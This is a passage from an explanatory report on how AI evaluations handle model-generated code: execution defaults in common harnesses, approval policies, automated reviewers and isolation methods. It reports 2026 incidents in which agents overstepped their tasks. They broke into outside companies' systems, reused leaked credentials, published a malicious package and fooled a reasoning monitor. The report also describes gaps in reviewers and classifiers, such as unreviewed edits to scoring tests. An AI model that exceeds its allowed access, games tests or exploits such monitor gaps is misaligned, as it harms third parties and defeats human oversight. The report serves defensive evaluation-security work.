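Clear rules reduce the risk considerably in this example, but a one-in-five chance of intruding into a stranger's systems is still high. The Siren figures also come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting, and they count looking outside as well as getting out, so they can't give a real value of p.

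The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful. One wrong setting exposes every run in the same environment, and agents that can communicate share what they discover. In UK AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub. Incidents therefore come in clusters. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined one attack. For a given average rate of incidents, clustering makes a long quiet period more likely and the eventual failure larger.

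### Limits of the evidence

Most of the serious cases involved cybersecurity tasks and models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tasks reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. An incident rate from capture-the-flag exercises therefore can't be applied to HumanEval's short functions. OpenAI's first warnings involved a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, and Anthropic's October cases came from everyday web tasks. Those cases caused far less damage, but they show that agents also work around limits when nobody has asked them to attack anything.

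Most of what is publicly known comes from the organizations whose agents caused the incidents, and their explanations can change. On July 30, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). A month later, it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

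The METR and Redwood investigation is the main independent check, but it was limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the full extent of the break-in, and the investigators didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free model use. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its drafting.

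A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, Anthropic and UK AISI both said they planned to have METR review their cases.

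The published counts are minimums, because they include only incidents that someone detected and chose to disclose. Google knew in July of three cases in which its model had broken into real companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. It disclosed them in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company.

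## Setting the default for execution

An execution default is what a tool does with runnable output when the user has not configured anything. Some tools do not run the output until the user opts in, for example with a command-line flag or an environment variable. Others run it immediately, with or without a sandbox.

A switch that turns off code execution affects only the parts of a program that check it. OpenAI's HumanEval harness runs generated code in a single `exec` call, so disabling that line is enough. A larger evaluation may also run code when it installs packages, loads a model, opens a file or compares two answers, and if the switch doesn't cover one of these paths, code can still run there. Before choosing a default, an evaluator should list every place where outside text or files could be run as code.

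### Listing the execution paths

It's easy to miss that an answer checker may run model output, because a mathematics test doesn't look like an evaluation of code. A checker should treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and a quick way to do this is to pass both to `eval`, the Python function that computes the value of an expression. But an expression can also contain calls that open files or start programs, and `eval` runs those too.

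GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) reports a flaw in `math_equal`, the function that compares answers in verl, ByteDance's open-source framework for training language models by reinforcement learning. In versions up to 0.7.1, the function passed the model's own text to `eval`, so scoring an answer could run code on the evaluation machine, as the security company ZeroPath explains. GitLab says an attack is difficult, but an exploit is public, and ByteDance didn't respond when contacted about the flaw. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, describes a similar flaw in WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. WebArena's evaluator calls `eval` on text that an agent can influence by changing a page.

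The same mistake can occur before grading starts. *CVE-2026-61539* (Hatagale, 2026) reports that Xinference, a program that serves models to other software, used `eval` to read tool calls, which are a model's structured requests to use a tool. Code could therefore run on the model server before the output reached any grader. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.7.0.

`ast.literal_eval` is safer than `eval` because it accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), a study of how insecure training data affects generated code, shows it as the replacement for `eval`. However, `literal_eval` rejects fractions such as `1/2` because they are calculations, so a mathematics grader needs either a parser written for mathematical notation or a sandbox.

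Shell commands are another path, because a shell treats some characters as the start of a new command. If a grader pastes a file name from the agent into a shell command, a name containing those characters can make the grader run something its author never wrote. The usual remedy is to pass the program and its arguments as a list, without a shell. UK AISI's Inspect framework requires this form, as in `exec(["ls", dir])`, where `dir` can only be an argument to `ls`. The list helps only if the evaluator has chosen the program. *Taught by the Flawed* also has an example that splits a whole command from the user into a list, which still starts whatever program the user names.

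Files in some formats can run code when a program loads them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and some ways of loading YAML, a common settings format, have the same problem. If an agent saves its predictions in a pickle file inside its container and the grader loads that file on the host, any code the agent put in the file can run on the host. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* lists both formats as warning signs when the file comes from an agent. JSON avoids the problem because it can hold only data.

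Installing software can run code too, because some Python packages come with a build script that the installer executes. Installation can happen inside or outside the sandbox. In Inspect, a sample can have its own setup script, which runs inside the sandbox. Hawk, METR's system for running Inspect evaluations on a cluster of machines, uses a program called the runner to conduct the evaluation. METR's *Isolation Levels* says the runner installs the evaluation's own Python packages outside the sandboxes, but METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* says the `packages` setting installs packages into the sandbox. Anyone who depends on the difference should check where the installation happens.

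Some model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub also include Python files that have to run before the model can load, and a setting called `trust_remote_code` is supposed to control whether they can run. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, repeatedly failed to apply the setting everywhere it loaded this code. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), published in January, describes how vLLM loaded such files at startup without checking the setting.

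Another advisory followed in March, for two vLLM files that hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` and so overrode a user's explicit `False`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026) lists versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected. Two earlier fixes had missed both lines because they dealt with different code paths, according to GCVE's *GHSA-7972-PG2X-XR59*. In September, GCVE's *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')* reported a loader for another model that ignored the setting in versions before 0.28.0. In all of these cases, remote code could still run for users who had refused it. Developers can make such gaps less likely by sending every load through one function that checks the setting.

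Custom graders belong on the list even when a sandbox exists, because Inspect runs the graders' own Python code outside it. Hawk also runs the task's Python code outside the sandboxes, in a runner that can access credentials that the sandboxes can't.

A company that lets customers write graders can't accept this arrangement. Langfuse (2026), which hosts monitoring and evaluation tools for thousands of teams, assumed that practically anyone could submit untrusted code to a system holding other customers' data. It can run users' graders in dedicated cloud functions, and it advises people who host the software themselves to let these functions write logs but not access databases, secrets or storage. A research group usually trusts the people who write its graders, but a trusted grader can still contain an `eval` that runs an agent's text as code.

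Some model providers run code or web searches on their own servers when the model calls a tool. The evaluator's sandbox rules don't apply there, so METR advises treating access to these tools as network access.

The list applies, for example, to a HumanEval run in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness with a downloaded model running on vLLM. The installer runs first, then vLLM loads the model repository, and then the harness tests the generated functions. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* documents one flag for code from the Hub, `--trust_remote_code`, and another for tasks that execute Python, `--confirm_run_unsafe_code`. Neither flag controls the installation. With an old version of vLLM and one of the affected models, the repository's code can run even without `--trust_remote_code`.

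### What common tools do by default

OpenAI commented out the `exec` call in its HumanEval harness so that users would have to read a disclaimer before running anything. To enable the call, a user opens `execution.py`, finds the warning and removes the comment mark, which is hard to do by accident. But the edit stays in that copy of the harness, so the next person to use it gets a tool that executes code by default.

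Hugging Face's `code_eval` metric, which implements the same benchmark's grading, runs generated code only if the environment variable `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL` equals 1. Otherwise, it stops and prints a long warning that generated code, though very unlikely to be malicious, may be destructive because the model lacks capability or alignment. Once a user has set the variable, the metric runs four programs at a time, each with a three-second limit by default. It doesn't check whether it is inside a container.

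BigCode's harness runs model-generated programs only if the user sets the `--allow_code_execution` flag, which is off by default. An April 2025 copy of BigCode's instructions, held by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, also describes how to generate programs and run them in separate steps. With `--generation_only`, the harness saves the programs to a file without running them. The user can then start one of BigCode's Docker images, make the file available inside it as read-only, and run the tests there. Some tasks, such as describing code in words, don't need execution because they are scored with BLEU.

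Users of EleutherAI's harness can similarly pass `--confirm_run_unsafe_code` to confirm that they understand the risk of tasks that run Python. For users unwilling to take that risk, EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) suggests `--predict_only`, which saves the model's answers and skips the scoring.

Programs built around a harness can change its default. Cerebras, a chip company, includes a wrapper for BigCode's harness in its training software. The wrapper keeps execution off and turns generation-only mode on, so users must change two settings before any generated code runs. Another wrapper could turn execution on for all its users. The outermost program's default is the one that matters, because users start that program.

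EvalScope, another evaluation framework, has the opposite default and runs generated code in the local environment unless the user chooses otherwise. Its HumanEval page documents this default and strongly recommends a sandbox, but it also lists a sandbox as a requirement of the benchmark and includes sample commands that turn one on. EvalScope's *Sandbox Environment Usage* confirms that `enabled` is false by default. To use a sandbox, the user has to install an extra package, have Docker on a local or remote machine, and set `enabled` to true.

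EvalScope's switch therefore turns on isolation, while the switches in the other harnesses turn on execution. A BigCode user who forgets the flag has to restart the run. An EvalScope user who forgets the setting gets a complete set of scores, but every generated program has run on their own machine. The switch has also changed from `--use-sandbox` on an earlier EvalScope page to `--sandbox '{"enabled": true}'` on the current one, so anyone copying an old command should check that the sandbox starts.

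Inspect's standard tools for shell commands, Python and file editing can't run until the evaluator specifies a sandbox for the sample, the task or the whole evaluation. This doesn't guarantee isolation, because the evaluator can specify `local`, which provides no sandbox.

With Docker, Inspect also blocks any mount that would let the sandbox write to the host. A mount makes a folder on the host visible inside a container. Even one writable folder can be dangerous if it holds the container's own settings, because an agent could change them and give later samples more privileges. An evaluator can share the folder as read-only, copy the files in, or set `unsafe_allow_writable_host_mounts` to true. That setting applies to every service in the Docker Compose file, which describes the containers, and skips Inspect's checks that read-only mounts stay read-only. UK AISI warns that the checks cover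 only mounts. Containers with special privileges, or with access to host devices or Docker's control socket, can still reach the host.

Hawk goes further and blocks Inspect's `local` option, with no opt-out. METR did this because an agent's commands would otherwise run as the runner's user, with access to the runner's credentials and files. Hawk checks the sandbox named by the task and the one named by each sample, even when one overrides the other. It also disables the part of Inspect that provides `local`, in case a task changes its sandbox later or a user resumes an old run. A test that needs no sandbox, such as a set of questions with written answers, can still run without one.

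### The argument over opt-in switches

An opt-in switch is meant to interrupt people who don't know that a tool runs code. Software outside AI has similar safeguards, such as those in Org, a note-taking system for the Emacs editor that can run code inside a document. According to GNU's *17.13 Code Evaluation and Security Issues*, Org asks for confirmation by default so that casual users don't run untrusted code by accident, and people who run code often can relax the prompts.

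The main argument for leaving the rest to the user is that a harness often can't detect what kind of environment it is running in. An evaluator may start it on a rented virtual machine that contains nothing valuable and delete the machine an hour later. Requiring a container inside that machine would add work but little protection.

*Programming Capabilities*, a Northeastern University course assignment, asks students to test SmolLM v2, a 360-million-parameter model that solves about 12% of HumanEval and can run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Such a small model has little ability to plan an attack on its sandbox, so the likely accidents are endless loops and clumsy file operations. A time limit and a separate user account would deal with most of them.

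Some machines can't run containers. BigCode's Docker commands start with `sudo`, which requires administrator rights, and users of shared university clusters often don't have those. If every harness required Docker, some of these users would write their own loop around `exec` and might leave out the time limit.

But users without containers can still generate code on one machine and run it on another. BigCode and EleutherAI both let them save the outputs and move them to a machine with a sandbox. Students in the Northeastern course also write separate programs to generate and execute solutions. According to the assignment, this helps the work survive crashes and lets each step use a different machine. The lack of Docker on a cluster is therefore a better reason to turn off grading there than to run untrusted code on it.

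One argument against relying on a switch is that setting it doesn't change the permissions the model's code runs with. BigCode's instructions use the same `--allow_code_execution` flag in a command for the user's own machine and in a command for a container, so someone who finds the flag in a colleague's script can't tell from it whether anything protects the host.

Copying also defeats the purpose of the warning. BigCode's first complete example, which doesn't use a container, already includes the flag, and the advice to read the warning comes afterwards. Hugging Face's metric prints its warning only when the variable is missing, and the warning ends with the two lines of Python that set the variable. Once someone puts those lines in a notebook, everyone who copies the notebook runs the code without seeing the warning.

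Third-party guides also include the flag, such as one on SharedContext that has `--allow_code_execution` in a command for users to paste. That guide sensibly runs the tests in BigCode's container, but a reader who doesn't have Docker could drop the container part of the command and keep the flag. If a coding agent sets up the evaluation, it can also add the flag itself, so that no person has decided to allow execution.

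Switches are still useful because they prevent execution by users who haven't changed any settings, though they can't protect anyone else. They are a reasonable minimum for a small harness whose developers can't supply a sandbox. Relying on a switch alone is harder to justify in a framework that already includes Docker support, because the framework could start the container itself and refuse to run if that failed.

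The design of a switch also affects how well it works. `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL` can stay in a shell's start-up file for years and apply to every later run, while a command-line flag appears in the command for each run. Inspect's `unsafe_allow_writable_host_mounts` is better still because its name describes the protection the user gives up, and the setting is in the task's files, where a reviewer can find it.

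### Design rules from Hawk

Hawk's default is designed for settings where some users are expected to make mistakes and some code is expected to be hostile. Hawk has two isolation levels, standard for tasks that can't run under tighter limits and strict for everything else.

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Usually the host's own | A boundary between the sandbox and the host's kernel, except for services that use a graphics processor |
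| Root user inside the sandbox | Has a container's usual powers | Keeps only a few powers |
| Programs gaining extra privileges | Possible | Blocked |
| Internet access | Off unless the task asks for it | Off unless the person configuring the evaluation allows it |

If a user names no level, Hawk uses the default of that installation, which is standard unless its operator chose strict.

Strict fails closed, meaning that Hawk refuses to run when a protection is missing. If the installation has no hardened runtime (the software or small virtual machine that separates the sandbox from the host's kernel), the run doesn't start. If a task requests internet access that the evaluation doesn't allow, Hawk stops with an error naming the setting. It also rejects tasks that add samples while they run. Most refusals happen before the first sample runs, so METR advises starting with one small run. But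 when an evaluation is split across several machines, one part can fail after samples in another part have started.

The rule has exceptions. Hawk refuses a sample that has no sandbox if the user writes `strict`, but allows it if strict is only the installation's default. An evaluation in which a person does the task runs at standard even where the default is strict, but Hawk refuses it if the user asks for strict. If Hawk chose a hardened runtime itself, it can fall back to another one, and it records the reason in the runner's log. It generally refuses to replace a runtime that the user named.

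Under strict, a user's list of permitted websites replaces the task's own list, and Hawk drops everything else without an error. Mistakenly blocking a website is safer than mistakenly allowing one, but it can still distort the results. An agent that can't reach a website it needs will see failed connections and may score lower for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Hawk also lets a task entry raise the isolation level but not lower it. A user can set a whole evaluation to standard and mark one dangerous task as strict, but if the evaluation is set to strict, Hawk rejects any entry that specifies standard. Similarly, hardened runtimes don't support graphics processors (GPUs), but requesting a GPU isn't enough to move a task out of the hardened runtime. The user has to set `allow_gpu` separately.

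This protects the level but not every setting that goes with it. An entry's isolation settings replace most of those chosen for the whole evaluation, so an evaluator who requires a read-only file system has to repeat that requirement in the entry. An entry can also stay at `strict` and still allow access to the entire internet, as one does in METR's own example. A reviewer therefore has to read the exceptions as well as check that the level is `strict`.

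Hawk also rejects any container option that isn't on a list of those METR has reviewed. Each release of container software adds options, and some may weaken a sandbox in unforeseen ways. Hawk's list blocks these new options by default, whereas a list of forbidden options would let them through. Hawk even rejects `privileged: yes`, because the value must be true or false.

Hawk is less strict about unrecognized keys at the top of the configuration file. It passes most of them to Inspect but rejects some, such as `sandbox`. A misspelt `isolation` key would therefore go to Inspect, and unless Inspect rejected it, the evaluation would run at the installation's default isolation level.

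Where a check runs matters as much as what it covers. Hawk's runner checks a task's settings and gives helpful errors, but the task's own Python code runs in the same process and could bypass the check, and METR assumes it will. The binding check happens in Kubernetes, the system that starts the cluster's containers, after all other software has made its changes. This still leaves gaps, since a compromised runner could alter the network rules for its own sandboxes.

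Evaluators should also record the level with the results. A configuration file that names no level can default to standard on one installation and strict on another, so the file alone isn't a sufficient record. METR notes that levels may become more restrictive in new releases, so the same level name can mean different protections in different versions. A useful record would include the level Hawk applied, the runtime, any exceptions such as `allow_gpu`, and the Hawk version. With these, another group can repeat the run under the same limits, and an investigator can find every run exposed to a flaw discovered later.

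The table compares the defaults. The last column applies when the user has turned on execution or chosen the option named in the third column.

| Tool | Default | Switch or setting | What then protects the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's HumanEval harness | Doesn't run generated code | Remove the comment mark in `execution.py` | A time limit, a few disabled functions and any sandbox the user adds |
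| Hugging Face's `code_eval` | Stops with a warning | `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL="1"` | A time limit and any sandbox the user adds |
| BigCode's harness | Doesn't run generated code | `--allow_code_execution` | A container, if the user starts the harness in one |
| EleutherAI's harness | Asks for confirmation on tasks that run Python | `--confirm_run_unsafe_code` | Any sandbox the user adds |
| EvalScope | Runs HumanEval code on the local machine | `enabled: true` in the sandbox settings | A Docker container or a remote sandbox server |
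| Inspect | Shell tools need a named sandbox | `docker` | A container that can't write to host folders |
| Inspect | Shell tools need a named sandbox | `local` | Only the limits of the user's account |
| Hawk, standard | Runs commands in a sandbox and refuses `local` | No switch permits `local` | Usually an ordinary container |
| Hawk, strict | Refuses to run if a protection is missing | `isolation: strict`, or the operator's default | An unprivileged container, usually with a kernel boundary |

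## Approving commands one at a time

An execution default determines in advance whether a model's commands may run. An approval policy instead sends individual commands to a reviewer, and each command waits until the reviewer decides. The reviewer can be a set of fixed rules, a person or another model.

Approval policies cover the tool calls that an agent makes while it works, so they would have nothing to review in HumanEval.

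### From proposed command to log entry

An evaluator may want an agent to read files freely but ask before doing anything else. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes how to set this up in Inspect with two approvers. The first is an allowlist for the `bash` tool containing `ls`, `echo` and `cat`, and the second is a person who reviews everything else.

If the agent proposes `rm -r build`, Inspect first checks that the call is well-formed. It then looks for an approver whose pattern matches the tool's name and, if the policy requires it, the arguments. The allowlist approver doesn't list `rm`, so it passes the call to the person. Inspect rejects any call that matches no approver, so an incomplete policy fails closed.

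An approver can make five decisions:

- approve the call
- modify it, so that it runs with different arguments
- reject it, in which case the model receives an explanation and can try something else
- escalate it to the next approver
- terminate the sample.

A person at the terminal can't modify a call, because Inspect gives them no way to type in a new one.

The log records the call the model proposed, the decision and any modified version of the call. It is less complete for agents that run their own tool calls and connect to Inspect through a bridge, because a command logged as approved may never have run. The log also omits approvals by the `auto` approver, which allows calls without asking anyone, so an evaluator who wants a full record has to use a different approver.

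### Fixed rules

Fixed rules take almost no compute to run and always give the same result for the same input. They work best when an argument has only a few possible values. Inspect's tool for operating a graphical desktop has an `action` argument with values such as `left_click`, so one rule can send every click to a person for approval.

Shell commands are harder to sort this way, because a rule checks only the text, while the effect depends on what the shell and other programs do with it. A line that begins with a harmless `cat` can contain a second command. An agent can also write a script in one step and run it in the next with a command that includes the file's name but not its contents. A list of forbidden phrases will always have gaps, since there are many ways to write the same instruction. An allowlist is safer, but it permits everything the listed programs can do, so a rule that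 allows `python` allows any Python code.

Many people have such rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, and these rules are nearly as broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) covers OpenAI's coding agent, Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name). It reports that a sizable minority of the agent's users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`.

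OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends precise rules such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. Even that rule allows more than it appears to, because the agent may have written some of the tests.

### A person

A person can judge a command in context, but this takes a lot of time. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 samples, the agent issues 40 commands in each, and a reviewer needs 10 seconds per decision:

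1,000 × 40 × 10 seconds = 400,000 seconds ≈ 111 hours.

That is nearly three working weeks for one person, and the agents have to wait whenever the reviewer is away.

METR's Hawk lets people answer approval requests while an evaluation is running. By default, a request waits until somebody answers, so a run can stall overnight. If `approval_timeout_minutes` is set, Hawk rejects any request left unanswered for that long. The run can then continue, but the agent may score lower just because nobody was there to review its command. When Hawk splits an evaluation across several machines, each has its own approval server, and the plain `hawk acp` command connects only to the newest server. A reviewer has to connect to the others separately to see their requests.

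Reviewers also stop paying attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this happened within weeks in Claude Code, where users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 they approved 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

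Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked the command 937 times (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 10 seconds per decision, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth prompt in just over eight minutes.

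Combining the testers' review with auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an evaluator protecting real systems might do considerably better than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. The decline over a session is still a concern for evaluations, where asking about every command would produce thousands of prompts.

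### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces the number of commands users have to approve, because most can run inside it without permission. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write in its working folder and connect to approved servers, and prompts the user when a command needs something else. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

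Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. An automatic reviewer denied seven of those 720. Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The table applies these ratios to the 40,000 commands in the example.

| Arrangement | Decisions for a person | Time at 10 seconds each |
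|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every command | 40,000 | 111 hours |
| A sandbox cuts prompts by 84%, as at Anthropic | 6,400 | 18 hours |
| A person reviews 7.2% of commands, as in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot | 2,880 | 8 hours |
| A model reviews that 7.2%, and a person handles what remains | 12 | 2 minutes |

These are rough estimates, because the ratios come from office programming and depend on how each sandbox is configured. Claude Code also ran some safe commands without a prompt before it had a sandbox, so the 84% isn't a share of all commands. The differences between the rows are still large enough to show that an evaluator should set up the sandbox before deciding who reviews the remaining commands.

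### A model

Claude Code's auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

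The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

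In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but incorrectly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps out instructions hidden in a web page. But the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made the name up. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex receives tool output and can make read-only checks. This gives it more information, but can also expose it to hostile text in that output.

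Codex's reviewer checks only actions that need approval, mostly requests to go beyond the sandbox. In tests on synthetic cases, it denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. The reviewer also doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox, which in an evaluation could include changing the tests that determine its score. Auto mode wouldn't review those changes either if the tests are in the project folder, because it doesn't review edits there.

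Automatic reviewers can improve with testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code and data it was protecting. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Evaluators can also use model reviewers in Hawk by listing models in order of preference.

### Tests on the 2026 incidents

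OpenAI and Anthropic both checked whether their automatic reviewers would have stopped the agents that broke into outside systems. Neither company had been using these reviewers in the evaluations where the break-ins happened. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of its three main incidents.

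These results suggest that approvals would have helped, but they are weaker evidence than a live test would be. A live agent might respond to a refusal by looking for another route, as many of these agents did when they met other obstacles, but a recorded agent can't. Flagging most of the dangerous actions may also be too little when hundreds of agents share what they learn, because they may need only one success.

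Anthropic's assessment also supports hiding the agent's explanations from a reviewer. A separate monitor that read the model's reasoning after the run missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

### Effects on the score

Denying a command changes the rest of the sample. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its reviewer's denials, helped by the reviewer's explanation. When this happens in an evaluation, the score reflects both the agent and the reviewer.

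Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many samples. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of commands, it will block about 160 of the 40,000 in the example. If the errors are independent, the share of samples with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^40 ≈ 15%.

Repeated refusals can also end a sample early. Inspect ends a bridged agent's sample after three rejected responses in a row. Claude Code stops an unattended run after three consecutive denials or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The evaluator has to decide whether such a sample counts as a failure.

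Other safeguards can change behaviour even more. OpenAI tested how readily a model would attack systems outside the scope of its task. In preliminary experiments, Codex's normal harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research. A test with every safeguard on is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do without them.

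Evaluators can limit the distortion by ending a sample at the first serious violation instead of letting the agent try again. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators who let the agent continue should report how many commands the reviewer rejected, how many requests timed out and how many samples ended early. They should also name the reviewing model and its version, because a new reviewer can change the scores even if the agent stays the same.

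### When approvals are worth the cost

Approvals work best alongside isolation, since any reviewer can be wrong about what the user wants. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that also asked it to send out credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped, because the instruction came from the user. An evaluation has the same weakness if its tasks come from a poisoned benchmark, because the reviewer may treat the task prompt as the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even when the classifier is on.

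METR recommends adding live human approvals to high-risk runs because isolation doesn't check what an agent does within the limits it sets. Approvals are particularly useful when an evaluator has deliberately given an agent internet access, since a stronger sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of that access.

Suppose an evaluator plans 20 such runs with 200 commands each, and 7.2% of the commands need review, as in OpenAI's snapshot. A person would have 288 decisions to make, or about 14 per run, far fewer than 50. At a full minute each, this would take under five hours. For the evaluation with 1,000 short samples, the time is better spent on a stronger sandbox.

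## Choosing how strongly to isolate the code

Execution switches and approval policies determine which commands run. If a harmful command gets past them, the damage depends on how the code is isolated. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools a model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops a model from escaping to the machine underneath, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can contact. An evaluation can be strong on one axis and weak on another, as when an agent can't leave its virtual machine but can still harm strangers through an open internet connection.

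Methods of host isolation differ mainly in which program handles the code's requests. Suppose a model adds a line to `incr_list` that opens `/home/ana/notes.txt`, a private file on a researcher's laptop. Without a sandbox, the laptop's kernel opens the file, because the harness runs under the researcher's account.

### Guards inside the Python process

The weakest protection runs in the same Python process as the generated code. Before HumanEval's harness executes an output, it calls a function named `reliability_guard`. This replaces about 30 Python functions with `None`, including those that delete files, change permissions or start other programs, so any later call to them fails. Hugging Face uses an adapted copy of the guard in its `code_eval` metric.

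The guard doesn't replace `open`, so the extra line in `incr_list` still works. The harness runs each program in a temporary folder, but a full path such as `/home/ana/notes.txt` points outside it. Opening a file for writing erases its contents, even though the guard disables the functions for deleting files.

The guard is only meant to stop a program from accidentally interfering with the test, for example by killing other processes. Because it shares an interpreter and memory with the code it restricts, a single omission from its blocklist can expose everything the user's account can reach.

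A list of permitted constructs is safer than a list of forbidden functions. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that parses a program, rejects anything outside a chosen subset of Python, and executes the rest statement by statement with added controls. On a test set derived from HumanEval, the system blocked all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. In a separate speed test, the median delay was 0.19 milliseconds, though one program was delayed by 520 milliseconds.

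A language model made the unsafe programs by inserting known types of fault into simple functions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checker catches code that a model writes specifically to get past it. A flaw in the checker would again expose the user's files, because the program still runs as an ordinary process under the user's account.

### Separate processes and operating-system rules

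HumanEval's harness runs each output in a separate process with a time limit, so a crash or an endless loop doesn't stop the whole run. The guard can also cap the process's memory, but only if the caller supplies a limit. These measures don't affect the request for the researcher's notes, because the process still runs under the researcher's account.

If the code runs under a separate user account, the kernel blocks it from reading your private files unless their permissions let other accounts read them. A single private file with careless permissions is therefore enough to cause a leak.

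An older tool, `chroot`, makes a process treat one folder as the top of the file system. If the process tries to open `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the kernel looks for that path inside the folder and finds nothing. According to an article from Docker, a process running as root, the Linux administrator account, could break out of the folder, and any process inside can still see the machine's other processes and try to kill them.

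Current Linux systems offer more precise rules. Seccomp can block types of system calls that a program should never need, but it can't filter by file name because it receives only the memory address where the name is stored. Landlock can limit which folders a process may read or change. Bubblewrap can give a process a file system that contains only selected folders. If the process tries to open a file outside those folders, Landlock returns a permission error, while under bubblewrap the file's path doesn't exist.

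Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a tool that combines seccomp and Landlock to run agents' commands without administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules fixed in advance. A small supervising program handles requests that depend on circumstances, such as a connection to a particular server. It can also set an agent's file changes aside until the user accepts or discards them. Sandlock fails closed on Linux versions older than 6.12, which lack some of the features it needs.

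Sandlock behaved as its rules required in ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, but those checks don't show that it would resist a determined attack. The host's kernel enforces all the rules, so a single kernel flaw could defeat them. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock covers and recommend microVMs where hostile users share a machine.

### Containers

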